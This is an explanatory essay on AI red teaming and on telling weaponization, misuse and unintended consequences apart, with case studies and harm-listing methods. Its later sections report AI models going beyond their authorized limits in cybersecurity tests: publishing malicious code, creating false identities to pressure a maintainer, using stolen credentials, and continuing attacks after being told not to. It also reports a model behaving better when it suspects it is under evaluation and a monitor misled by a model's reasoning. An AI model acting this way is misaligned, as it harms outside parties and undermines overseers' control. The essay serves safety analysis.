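# Anticipating how AI systems could be weaponized, misused or cause unintended harm at scale

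## Red-team analysis and the questions it asks before release

Red-team analysis is the structured questioning of a plan or system to find what could go wrong and what someone could exploit. Before a company releases an AI system, a red team can ask how an attacker might turn it into a weapon, how people might misuse it, and what unintended harm it might do once millions of people use it. Adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a finished system misbehave, is currently the best-known part of this work.

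A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that has learned patterns from a very large amount of text, and often images and sound, and can respond to almost any request in ordinary language. It can draft a letter, write software or explain a medical test. People rarely use the model on its own. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI system as one or more models plus the data inputs, hardware, software and interfaces that work with them. In a chatbot, the model composes the replies, and the company adds a chat window, tools such as web search, and safeguards, which are measures that make misuse or failure less likely or less harmful. A safeguard can be inside the model, such as a trained tendency to refuse some requests, or outside it, such as monitoring or a limit on who gets access.

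How much harm a model can do depends heavily on the system around it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model that helps with creative writing in one product and summarizes patient records in another. If the model invents a detail, it could be dangerous in a medical file, even though the same kind of invention is harmless in a story.

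Nobody can write out a full list of such uses in advance. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people who carry out or take part in red teaming and heard several reasons. Users can type anything, and the model's range of replies is almost unlimited. Developers do not know everything in the training data, so they cannot predict everything the model has learned from it. Other companies adapt the model to purposes its developer never considered. One auditor said that without a sense of how a model might be used, it is "kind of hard to conceptualize what even is a harm."

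### From war games to prompts

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son developed for the Prussian army in the early nineteenth century. Blue pieces stood for the Prussians and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Department of Defense set up formal red teams, and an Army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to scrutinize their own side's plans as a whole, including the planners' assumptions.

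Computer security adopted red teaming in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency began to assess classified systems by having independent teams act as attackers. Singh and colleagues sort the established methods into three families. Alternative analysis means building the strongest case for a different reading of the facts. Simulation means acting out a situation, and includes the pre-mortem, in which participants assume the plan has already failed and try to explain why. Vulnerability probes collect evidence of how a real system breaks. Security professionals distinguish red teaming, which examines an organization's people and procedures along with its technology, from penetration testing, which looks for weaknesses in a particular target.

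Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018. In 2022 OpenAI brought in experts to examine its image generator DALL-E 2. That same year, Anthropic paid crowdworkers to write prompts that drew harmful replies from its models, and DeepMind used one language model to generate test cases for another. In August 2023 visitors to the hacker conference DEF CON searched for 21 kinds of fault in models from eight developers. That October a US executive order described AI red teaming as organized testing to find weak points in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developer's help.

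Red-teaming narrowed over time. Singh and colleagues found that its most common form had become "interactive prompting," in which a tester types requests into a finished model and looks for bad replies. Some security veterans objected, and one described the job as telling a company that it "needed to have a risk assessment" rather than attacking its models.

Later interviews support this. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of adversarial prompts. Twenty described red teaming as a search through possible prompts for ones that succeed, and 19 worked only with single exchanges of one prompt and one reply. The interviewers concluded that this outlook leaves out the context of use and who bears the risk. Fifteen of the 22 were doctoral students and only three came from industry, so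 the finding describes the makers of public test data better than company teams.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) shows gaps in published work on both AI and cybersecurity red teams. None of the 99 AI papers it charted reported the planning that precedes an engagement or the search for flaws in ordinary software, and none of the 69 cybersecurity papers reported an attack on an AI component. Sinha and colleagues want the two fields to merge, since an attacker will target the weakest part of a system, whichever field covers it. Their opponents reply that AI differs in kind from other software and that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a rapidly changing field. A merger would restore attention to whole systems but would not by itself extend it to society at large because, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, cybersecurity teams have mostly focused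 on harm to the organization that owns the system.

### System-level and model-level analysis

Majumdar and colleagues propose restoring red teaming's wider scope by working at two levels. Model-level red teaming tests the model itself, mostly through prompts, to find its limits, edge cases and risks. System-level red teaming covers the product's whole life cycle, which they divide into seven stages.

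| Stage | What the red team examines |
|---|---|
| Inception | Whether the problem needs AI, whom the project affects, how the system could cause harm |
| Design | How components might interact badly, and how users might game the system or rely on it too much |
| Data | Which people the data leave out, whether an outsider could corrupt the data, what private facts they expose |
| Development | The security of the developers' tools and of the outside software they build on |
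| Deployment | Behavior with real users and real loads, and what happens when an update fails |
| Maintenance | Gradual loss of accuracy, growing bias, alarms so frequent that staff ignore them |
| Retirement | Stored data, and the people and services that still depend on the system |

The two levels inform each other. The model testers decide what to try first based on where the product will run, and the system team revisits its risk estimate when the testers find a weakness in the model.

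At inception, before anyone has written code, the team challenges the idea. It asks whether the problem needs AI at all, what motives drive the project, how the project will affect different groups, what neighboring problems it might create, and how an adversary might exploit or manipulate the system after release. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that the team also imagine a product that works technically but fails commercially, ethically or socially. They also want it to consider how the product might "be weaponized, misused, or have unintended consequences at scale." Weaponization is deliberate use to attack, misuse is harmful use outside the intended purpose, and an unintended consequence is an effect that neither the maker nor the user aimed for.

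The people behind the project must then list what the system should do and what they cannot allow it to do. The second list tends to expose unstated assumptions. A bank planning an AI loan assistant might start with "approve good applications faster" and realize, when it lists what it could never accept, that nobody had thought about applicants with no credit history. At this stage the bank can still change the product or drop it, whereas a team that first sees the finished assistant can do little more than ask for repairs.

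These questions fit a product with a stated purpose, such as the loan assistant, better than they fit a general-purpose model, which has no single problem to solve. A model's developer can ask them about broad kinds of use. Each company that builds a product on the model then has to ask them again, with its own users in mind.

Majumdar and colleagues also want red teams to look at two orders of effect. First-order effects are properties of the immediate output, such as its accuracy, toxicity or bias. Second-order effects are the longer-term results of people using the system, such as shifts in behavior, society and the workforce. If a school gives its pupils an AI tutor, a wrong answer to an algebra question is a first-order effect, and a tester can find it in one conversation. If the pupils stop practicing algebra because the tutor is always available, that is a second-order effect, and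 every conversation a tester reads may still look excellent. Someone would have to anticipate the effect or watch the pupils over months to see it.

The framework is a proposal. Majumdar and colleagues argue for it from cybersecurity experience and systems theory, without testing it on a real product, and they concede that cybersecurity methods may not carry over to probabilistic systems.

### The dispute over its value

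Critics doubt whether AI red teaming, as companies practice it, makes anyone safer. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) applied the phrase "security theater" to it, a display of diligence that does little for security. They studied six early exercises, on systems such as GPT-4, Bing Chat and the first two versions of Claude, and found no agreement on scope, structure or how to judge success. Crowdworkers short of time kept returning to whichever harms were easiest to provoke, so harder ones may have gone untested. The public could see examples of the harmful behavior in only three of the six cases. Feffer and colleagues allowed that companies might use red teaming well in private, but objected to treating it as an answer to every regulatory concern. They also worked from public documents, which reveal little about the fixes companies make privately.

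Those systems are now old, but experimental evidence now supports the complaint about structure. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, then tested whether the wording of a red team's instructions changes what it finds. They rewrote five real instruction texts for three areas of harm at three levels of precision, producing 45 versions. The same AI attacker, using the same method throughout, produced 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Instructions that named a harm very broadly or very exactly led to more successful attacks than those in between. Instructions with examples did better than those without, and instructions that defined the harm did worse.

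Feffer and colleagues conclude that organizers decide the range of risks an exercise covers when they write its instructions. That conclusion is better supported than the advice about examples and definitions. The evidence on those features comes from just five source texts, so some other trait of the texts might explain the difference. Human testers might also respond differently from an AI attacker.

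The result also casts doubt on a popular statistic, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that draw out an unwanted response. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when this rate can count as a measurement of safety. If changing the instructions alone can change the rate, a model with a lower rate in a different exercise is not necessarily safer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a red team that finds no risks has not shown that the risks are low, because faults often go undetected, particularly when the team has little access or few resources.

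Practitioners accept many of these criticisms but still defend the work. By October 2024 Microsoft's team had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products, and Bullwinkel and colleagues draw lessons from them that overlap with the critics' demands. They advise teams to start from a possible real-world harm and work backward to its causes, and to test the whole product. Microsoft's testers also play ordinary users who mean no harm. In one operation they posed as people in distress to see how a chatbot would respond. In another they prompted an image generator for pictures of secretaries and bosses, 50 times per prompt, and counted the genders shown. In a third they found a well-known type of security flaw in an outdated component of a video-processing product. The flaw was unrelated to the AI model, so testing the model alone would have missed it. The product's engineers fixed it.

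They also argue that a red team can discover new harms, while a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a score, can measure only harms that somebody has already defined. For example, Ahmad and colleagues report that testers of OpenAI's speech model GPT-4o found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI built safeguards and automated tests in response.

Both accounts come from companies describing their own work, and neither compares products that had a red team with products that did not. They show that red teams find real faults and that companies repair some of them. They are much weaker evidence that few faults remain, and Bullwinkel and colleagues don't claim this. They argue that the work "will never be complete" and that the realistic aim is to make an attack cost more than it brings in.

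### Who does the work and what they can see

A company's own staff usually see the most, because they can examine a model while it is still in development, know what its makers expect of it, and can talk to the engineers. But they work for the company that wants to release it. Outside experts have less of a stake in the result and bring knowledge that the staff lack, for instance of medicine, law or a region's politics. Feffer and colleagues found that such experts typically had fairly open-ended assignments and sometimes got versions of the model without safeguards, whereas crowdworkers had strict time limits and could only send prompts and read the replies.

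The choice of which version to test matters as much as the choice of tester, and Ahmad and colleagues describe the trade-offs. An early model without safeguards gives an idea of its underlying capabilities but not of what the public will encounter. A later version with safeguards comes closer, though it may still lack the live product's monitoring and enforcement. Only the released system is fully realistic, and people are already using it by then, so tests before release can only approximate real conditions.

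Outside red-teamers also depend on the company to assign their work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of 10% for open-ended red teaming by third parties, because the developer praises outside experts in its policy but doesn't commit to any process for finding new kinds of risk. Public exercises could widen the search, but *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) notes that few people have tried to run them at scale, despite broad support for the idea.

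Independent evaluators have recently gained more access to AI companies. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how outside teams have applied their own methods to early versions of the company's models since GPT-4. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving employee-like access in October 2026 to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and workspace.

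These evaluators may not be allowed to publish everything they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, freely states METR's main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers can tell whether the findings rest on evidence they cannot check.

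Even with access, evaluators may get misleading results, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. In October 2026 Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved much less often than earlier models. Its outputs also mentioned far more often that it might be under evaluation, so Apollo lowered its confidence in the improvement.

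## Weaponization, misuse and unintended consequences told apart

Weaponization is the use of an AI system with intent to harm. Misuse is harmful use outside the system's intended purpose, even if the user meant well. An unintended consequence is a harmful effect that nobody aimed at. One event can fit more than one of these categories.

| Case | User intends harm? | Outside intended purpose? | Anyone aimed at the effect? | Label |
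|---|---|---|---|---|
| A swindler has a chatbot write messages in a bank's name | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weaponization and misuse |
| An army fires on its enemy with a targeting system made for that | Yes | No | Yes | Weaponization |
| A nurse pastes patient records into a public chatbot to save time, and private details leak | No | Yes | No | Misuse with an unintended consequence |
| Pupils stop practicing algebra because an AI tutor is always available | No | No | No | Unintended consequence |

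AI companies often use "misuse" more narrowly, to mean only malicious use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations by threat actors that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas such as surveillance, fraud and influence campaigns. Such a report would not include the nurse's case, although her hospital's patients may suffer as much as a fraudster's victims. Motives can also be mixed or unknowable. For example, users of the social network X had its AI edit photographs of real people into sexualized images, some perhaps to humiliate and some as a joke.

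Harm from weaponization, misuse or unintended consequences may or may not depend on scale, which is separate from the three questions. A hundred thousand invented letters to a ministry can bury the real replies to a public consultation, though one letter does little. The nurse's shortcut is a small breach until a whole health service adopts it. A country may run short of engineers if most of its pupils forget algebra, while a single pupil who forgets it can catch up. But one attack on a hospital's computers can do grave harm on the first day, without any growth in use.

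### Reasonably foreseeable misuse

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behavior or interaction with other systems. The intended purpose is the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents.

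Engineers used the idea of reasonably foreseeable misuse long before lawmakers applied it to AI. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide for writers of safety standards, defines it as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour." The standard for machinery gives examples, including lapses of concentration, taking the easiest route through a task, and pressure to keep a machine running. A worker who ties back a safety guard to finish sooner is breaking the instructions but doesn't mean to harm anyone. The designer has to plan for this behaviour because it is predictable.

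The definition covers both careless and malicious use because it depends only on whether the behavior was predictable, regardless of motive, and theft and fraud are at least as predictable as haste. ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, states that foreseeable misuse can be intentional or unintentional. The word "reasonably" limits the definition, so a maker need not plan for everything a person could conceivably do. Where that limit falls for a skilled and determined criminal is less settled, because the engineers who developed the concept were mostly thinking about accidents.

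LexisNexis' *EU AI Act and GPAI* (2025) notes that "intended purpose", a concept from product-safety law, fits awkwardly with general-purpose AI, which has no single aim. Providers can narrow the purpose by forbidding certain uses, but people may ignore the ban. CEE Legal Matters gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft prohibits using its assistant Copilot to filter job applications and someone at a company screens CVs with it anyway. Nobody in this example is malicious, and the employer may take on a provider's legal duties without noticing. A red team would miss this case if it considered only criminals or assumed that users would obey the ban.

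### Why purposive action has unanticipated results

Predictable behavior still surprises the people responsible for a product. In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton published an article that named five reasons why deliberate action has results that the actor did not anticipate. Mica (2015), in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, reports that sociologists almost unanimously credit the article with starting their debate on the subject.

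Ignorance is the most obvious cause of unintended consequences. People often lack the knowledge to predict a result, which Merton attributed to the difficulty of the task rather than to laziness. Some outcomes depend on more interacting circumstances than anyone could trace, and people usually have to act before they have learned all they could. Later lists, including Mica's, list complexity separately.

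Error is different because the actor has a wrong belief about the result. Merton paid special attention to habit, where the actor assumes, without checking whether conditions have changed, that what worked before will work again.

Merton used the phrase "imperious immediacy of interest" for cases where someone wants the intended result so much that they never consider the others. A company hurrying to launch a product before its rival could easily make this mistake. The knowledge needed to foresee the other results may be available, even within the company, but nobody stops to use it.

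Basic values can have a similar effect, because a person who feels bound by principle to do something may consider its consequences irrelevant. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic of hard work and thrift, which produced wealth and so undermined the austere life its followers valued. A present-day example would be a programmer who publishes a powerful model because they believe software ought to be free, without considering the consequences.

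The last source is the self-defeating prediction, a public forecast that becomes less likely to come true because it changes what people do. Merton pointed to Marx's prediction that workers would grow steadily poorer, which encouraged them to organize and so helped to slow that decline. Similarly, if a red team warns of a new kind of fraud and banks tighten their checks in time, the fraud never happens and the warning looks mistaken.

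Merton was explaining *unanticipated* results, which are not the same as *unintended* ones. A company may expect its medical chatbot to give some wrong answers and release it because it expects the benefits to be larger. Those wrong answers are unintended, but the company foresaw them. Merton's list does not explain such harm, and more imagination would not have prevented it, because the company already knew about it and had to decide whether it was acceptable. Some unanticipated harms are ones nobody could have foreseen, so pre-release analysis can do most about harms that the maker overlooked but somebody else could have pointed out.

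### Three hard cases

The drug company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals overlooked a harm in this way. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) recounts that the organizers of an arms-control conference in Switzerland asked the company to speak about how AI for drug discovery could be misused. The company's software proposed new molecules and penalized those it predicted to be toxic. Fabio Urbina and colleagues reversed that part of the scoring to reward predicted toxicity, and the program produced 40,000 candidates in under six hours. The researchers made none of them. They wrote that they had spent decades using computers to improve health, and that "the thought had never previously struck us." Merton's immediacy of interest describes this well, since a question from an outsider was enough to make them see the harm.

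The experiment was neither weaponization nor harmful misuse. The researchers deliberately used the software against its purpose to produce the list of candidates, but they did it to warn people and hurt no one. Someone who ran the same program in order to poison people would be weaponizing it as soon as they started. The label therefore applies to a particular person's use of the software and can't be determined from the software or its output.

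Experts disagreed about how much the result proved. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefense at George Mason University, said in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that past weapons programs had repeatedly found that what seemed possible in theory failed in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University replied that generating candidates quickly could still speed up such work. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* notes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a design program, but not that the candidates were toxic, because nobody tested them. The experiment is weak evidence about the step from a design to a working weapon.

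A person in crisis who relies on a general chatbot as a therapist wants help, and nobody intends harm. Whether this is misuse depends on the chatbot's intended purpose. If the provider offers it as a writing and research assistant and tells people not to rely on it for treatment, the use is outside that purpose, though easy to foresee. If the provider advertises it as something to talk to on bad nights, the same conversation is much closer to intended use, because under the EU definition promotional material helps to set the purpose. The provider can therefore change whether the use counts as misuse by rewriting its marketing, but the danger to the person stays the same. A red team should therefore examine the conversation under either label, as Microsoft's testers did when they posed as people in distress. The threat-actor model fits badly even if the user asks about self-harm, because the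 user it would guard against is the one who needs protection.

In 2026, AI models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, although no user wanted them to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had told seven models to find protected data in simulated networks. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm from the actions. To measure the most the models could do, it had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

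*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) had already disclosed similar events, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident. The instructions in those tests stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in its reasoning that its target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise.

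The break-ins were unintended consequences by the three questions. The testers asked for an attack only on a simulated target, testing was an authorized use of the models, and neither the testers nor the developers intended the break-ins. Only the lack of human intent distinguished the episode from weaponization, and it must have looked exactly like weaponization to the software maintainer, with an attacker, a false identity and a victim.

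In July Anthropic judged its own incidents to be closer to operational failures, but by September it attributed them partly to the models, which tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and pursued the task recklessly. AISI's experiments support the revised view. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation and added evidence to the model's summary of its earlier work that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even though it usually stated, when asked separately, that an attack would do real harm. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. These rates may not carry over to real systems because the replays were simulations, but a configuration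 mistake alone cannot explain them.

Both organizations might have foreseen more than they did. AISI acknowledges that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities grew. This closely matches Merton's error of habit. Anthropic had seen milder versions of the same behavior, but its tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope.

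### What the label changes

A red team that labels a harm wrongly will study the wrong people and propose the wrong remedy.

| Kind of harm | Whom or what to model | Evidence that counts | Safeguards that could work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | A threat actor's aims, skills and resources | Records of real attacks; measurements of what the system adds to an attacker's abilities | Refusals, identity checks, account bans, limits on access |
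| Misuse without ill will | An ordinary person who is hurried, misinformed or distressed | Records of how people really use the product; tests that imitate such users | Redesign, well-timed warnings, referral to someone who can help |
| Unintended consequence of intended use | The system's own behavior and everyone it affects | Long observation; comparison with people who don't use the system; incident reports | Isolation, live monitoring, retraining, slower release |

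An identity check would not have prevented the AISI incident, because the users were authorized government testers, but isolation from the internet would have. A flat refusal designed to stop an attacker could deprive the person in crisis of the only help at hand. Studying criminals will not reveal that pupils have stopped practicing algebra.

A safeguard built for one kind of harm can also prevent another. Anthropic found that the filters it had made to block cyberattacks by users of Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents, even though no user was attacking anyone in them. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning described the environment as simulated and the monitor treated that as true. Teams can use the category of harm to decide where to look first, but they should still test each safeguard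 against the other kinds.

### Is a tool neutral?

A familiar argument would make most of this analysis unnecessary. It holds that tools are neutral and only their users are responsible for harm. Spelled out, it has three premises:

- A tool does nothing except what its user chooses to do with it.
- The same tool can serve good or bad ends, so the user's choice decides which harm occurs.
- Responsibility for a harm belongs only to the person whose choice decided it.

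If all three are true, a maker has no duty to anticipate misuse.

The models in the 2026 tests took steps that no user had chosen, so they don't fit the premise that a tool, such as a hammer, does only what its user chooses. A defender of that premise can reply that the testers chose to run a hacking exercise with the internet connected and should answer for it. AISI largely accepts this, and says that its design choices partly enabled the behavior. But those choices don't explain why some models took unsanctioned actions more often than others. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, a figure that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. The runs were not identical, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the same institution was the user each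 time.

Urbina's experiment is the best evidence for the premise that the user's choice decides the harm. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes generative design methods as "indifferent to the sign of the objective they optimise." They work equally well in either direction, and a person has to pick one. This shows that the method is neutral, but a finished product also reflects its maker's decisions about defaults, safeguards and access, which affect how often harm occurs. In Anthropic's simulated version of its own incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%, with no change in the user.

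A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can inspect requests, refuse them and close accounts. A knife maker has no such control once a knife is sold. Defenders can argue that every useful thing makes some wrong easier and that nobody blames a knife maker for a stabbing, but this comparison is much less fair to the company than to a developer who has published a model for anyone to download and can't take it back. Even that developer chose what to release. Urbina and colleagues recommended offering such models through a controlled interface for this reason, though Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought regulation premature without proof that the technology readily leads to weapons.

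In ordinary judgment, blaming the user more does not mean blaming the maker less, although the premise about responsibility assumes it does. A burglar is fully guilty of a burglary, and a landlord who knew for months that the lock was broken has still failed the tenant. The strongest objection is that makers cannot answer for everything free adults later decide to do, or nobody would make anything useful. A standard of reasonable foreseeability answers much of this objection because it requires makers to plan only for predictable behavior. It is also compatible with blaming a deliberate attacker far more than the company whose product he abused.

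The argument is most persuasive for weaponization, where there is a guilty user. It is of little help to the nurse's patients. It leaves nobody responsible in the case of the pupils who forgot their algebra, because every user did what the maker had invited them to do.

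## Listing possible harms in advance

To plan for predictable behavior, a company first needs a written list of what people might do and who could get hurt. Many developers skip this step. *ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 32,000 model cards, the short documents in which developers describe their models. Developers completed the sections on intended uses and on bias, risks and limitations only 17% to 23% of the time.

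Teams that do make a list can choose among several methods, each of which tends to miss harms that another would find. To compare them, suppose a pharmacy chain is planning a chatbot to answer customers' questions about their medicines and reorder their prescriptions.

### Experts, incidents, taxonomies and bystanders

Expert interviews are an easy way to start. The interviewer chooses people who know the setting as well as people who know AI, and talks to each of them alone so that the first speaker doesn't influence the rest. Asking for a sequence of events helps, because a general worry about "errors" gives the team nothing to test. Experts see the harms of their own field. A pharmacist might explain that customers often identify their tablets by color, and that the color can change when the pharmacy switches suppliers, but probably won't think of an abusive former partner who uses the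 pharmacy's reordering service to learn someone's new address. A company that interviews only experts it already knows may also hear its own assumptions repeated.

The team can also search the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. For each incident involving a product like its own, the team works out the cause and checks whether the same cause is present in its plan. If a shop's chatbot once promised refunds that the shop didn't offer, the pharmacy's might promise a delivery date for a medicine that is out of stock. The database holds only what someone noticed and reported, so it would probably miss a slow decline in how well patients understand their own treatment.

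A harm taxonomy is a ready-made set of categories, and for each one the team tries to think of at least one way the product could cause that kind of harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) surveys several taxonomies. One sorts risks by who is accountable, into six types: diffusion of responsibility, harm that is "bigger than expected," harm that is "worse than expected," willful indifference, criminal weaponization and state weaponization. Another covers only malicious use, which it divides into threats to digital, physical and political security. The pharmacy team would get useful questions from the first, such as what happens if every rival chain licenses the same chatbot, but it would learn almost nothing from the second about mistaken medical advice, because no one intends that harm. A taxonomy's categories limit what the team looks for,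 and a team that has found a harm for every category may think it has finished.

Many of the people a product can hurt never use it. To find them, the team traces the product's effects beyond its users to the people who receive its output, the people it describes, the workers whose jobs it changes and anyone who loses an older service. The chatbot might send a message to a shared tablet and reveal a woman's pregnancy to her family. Counter staff might have to deal with customers it has annoyed. Customers without a smartphone might find their branch closed. A team working alone will list only the people it can picture, so it should show the list to some of those people and ask who is missing.

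### Hazards that need no attacker

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method that Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She argues that accidents often happen even though every part works as designed, because the parts interact unsafely. Analysts using STPA therefore look for instructions that would be dangerous in some circumstances, even if nothing breaks and nobody intends harm.

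The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, such as a patient's death, and the hazards, which are conditions of the system that could lead to a loss. One hazard for the pharmacy is that a customer with a dangerous symptom gets no human attention. The analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. In the pharmacy's diagram, the chatbot refers some messages to a pharmacist, the pharmacist advises the customer, and managers set the rules for referral. For each instruction, the analysts consider four ways it could be unsafe.

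| How an instruction can be unsafe | Example: the chatbot refers a message to a pharmacist |
|---|---|
| It is missing when needed | A customer mentions chest pain and the chatbot answers alone |
| It causes harm when given | The chatbot refers every trivial question, and urgent ones wait behind them |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The chatbot refers a suspected side effect after it has reordered the drug |
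| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The chatbot closes the case because the customer has gone quiet, before the pharmacist replies |

Finally, the analysts ask why each of these might happen. Perhaps managers cut referrals because pharmacists complained about their workload, and the managers had no report on what happened to customers the chatbot didn't refer. The remedy would be to give the managers that report. Testing the chatbot's replies, however thoroughly, would not have led the analysts to this remedy.

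STPA also suits the 2026 cybersecurity tests in which a configuration mistake let Anthropic's models attack real companies. An analyst using STPA would ask how the testers would find out that the network was open. That question is easier to think of in hindsight, but asking it doesn't require any insight into the models' motives.

The method covers only what the analysts include in the diagram. If customers stop seeing a doctor because the chatbot is convenient, the analysts will miss it unless they included the doctor. A general-purpose model on its own has no settled control structure to draw.

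Some design prompts are about scale, such as "What happens when 100 million people use this product?" The team describes one ordinary use, multiplies it, and asks who has to cope with the total. If a chatbot with 100 million users advises one in a hundred to see a doctor each month, a million people would seek appointments every month, even if all the advice was sensible. The weakness of this method is that it assumes the next 100 million people will behave like the first thousand and that doctors, rivals and thieves won't react.

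### The pre-mortem and the 30 percent figure

A pre-mortem assumes that a plan has failed and works backward to the possible reasons. Collins's *The premortem* sets out the procedure that psychologist Gary Klein described in 2007. The leader presents the plan and announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each team member privately writes down every possible reason, including those they would normally keep to themselves because of politeness or office politics. Starting with the project manager, they take turns reading out one reason each until the group has recorded them all. The manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

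In one of Klein's examples, a team was developing software for planners of air campaigns. During the pre-mortem, a previously silent member said that the algorithms wouldn't run efficiently on laptops in the field. It turned out that the developers had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The exercise made people feel free to say what they already knew, rather than helping them discover something nobody knew.

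Prospective hindsight means explaining a future event as though it had already occurred. Klein wrote that a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington had found that it increases "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%, and advocates of the pre-mortem often repeat the figure. According to Collins, the study found only that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers didn't assess the quality of the reasons, so the study doesn't support Klein's word "correctly."

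In 2010 Veinott and colleagues measured how confident 178 university students were in a lockdown plan for H1N1 flu before and after assessing it in one of five ways. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons or listing only its cons. Lower confidence may be healthy, but it does not show that the students had found the right problems.

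Gallop and Bischoff came closer to testing that in 2016. They assigned 101 experienced program managers and engineers to teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real project that had run into a serious problem its planners had missed. A panel of senior faculty scored the lists for creativity and plausibility and checked whether they included that problem. Teams that held a pre-mortem scored higher and identified the problem more often than teams that brainstormed. This is good evidence that the method can improve a list, although it comes from a single engineering case whose outcome was already known.

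A pre-mortem can also distort the list it produces. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three experiments and a pilot with 2,345 participants, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Those who did a pre-mortem became less overconfident, but they put more of the blame for their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck. They were also no more likely to do anything to improve their results. These were individuals thinking about their own performance, so a product team might behave differently. But a company's staff might naturally fill a list with hackers and careless customers and leave out their own rushed launch. A leader who suspects this can ask for causes of failure that the team could have prevented.

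### A pre-mortem on an AI-enabled terrorist attack

In October 2026, Stephen Casper and colleagues published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* through the Belfer Center, Harvard's research institute for science and international affairs. They imagine a major cyber, biological or chemical attack and ask which specific mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might have contributed to it, at any stage of a model's life. A terrorist is to blame for an attack, but identifying him doesn't help a developer decide what to change, so this focus on choices partly avoids the problem that Gandhi found.

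A "major" event in this project is a terrorist incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds taken from certain laws on advanced AI. In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper told Pazzanese (2026) that he and his coauthors wanted to help prevent such an attack or, if one happens anyway, to speed up an informed discussion so that it doesn't happen again.

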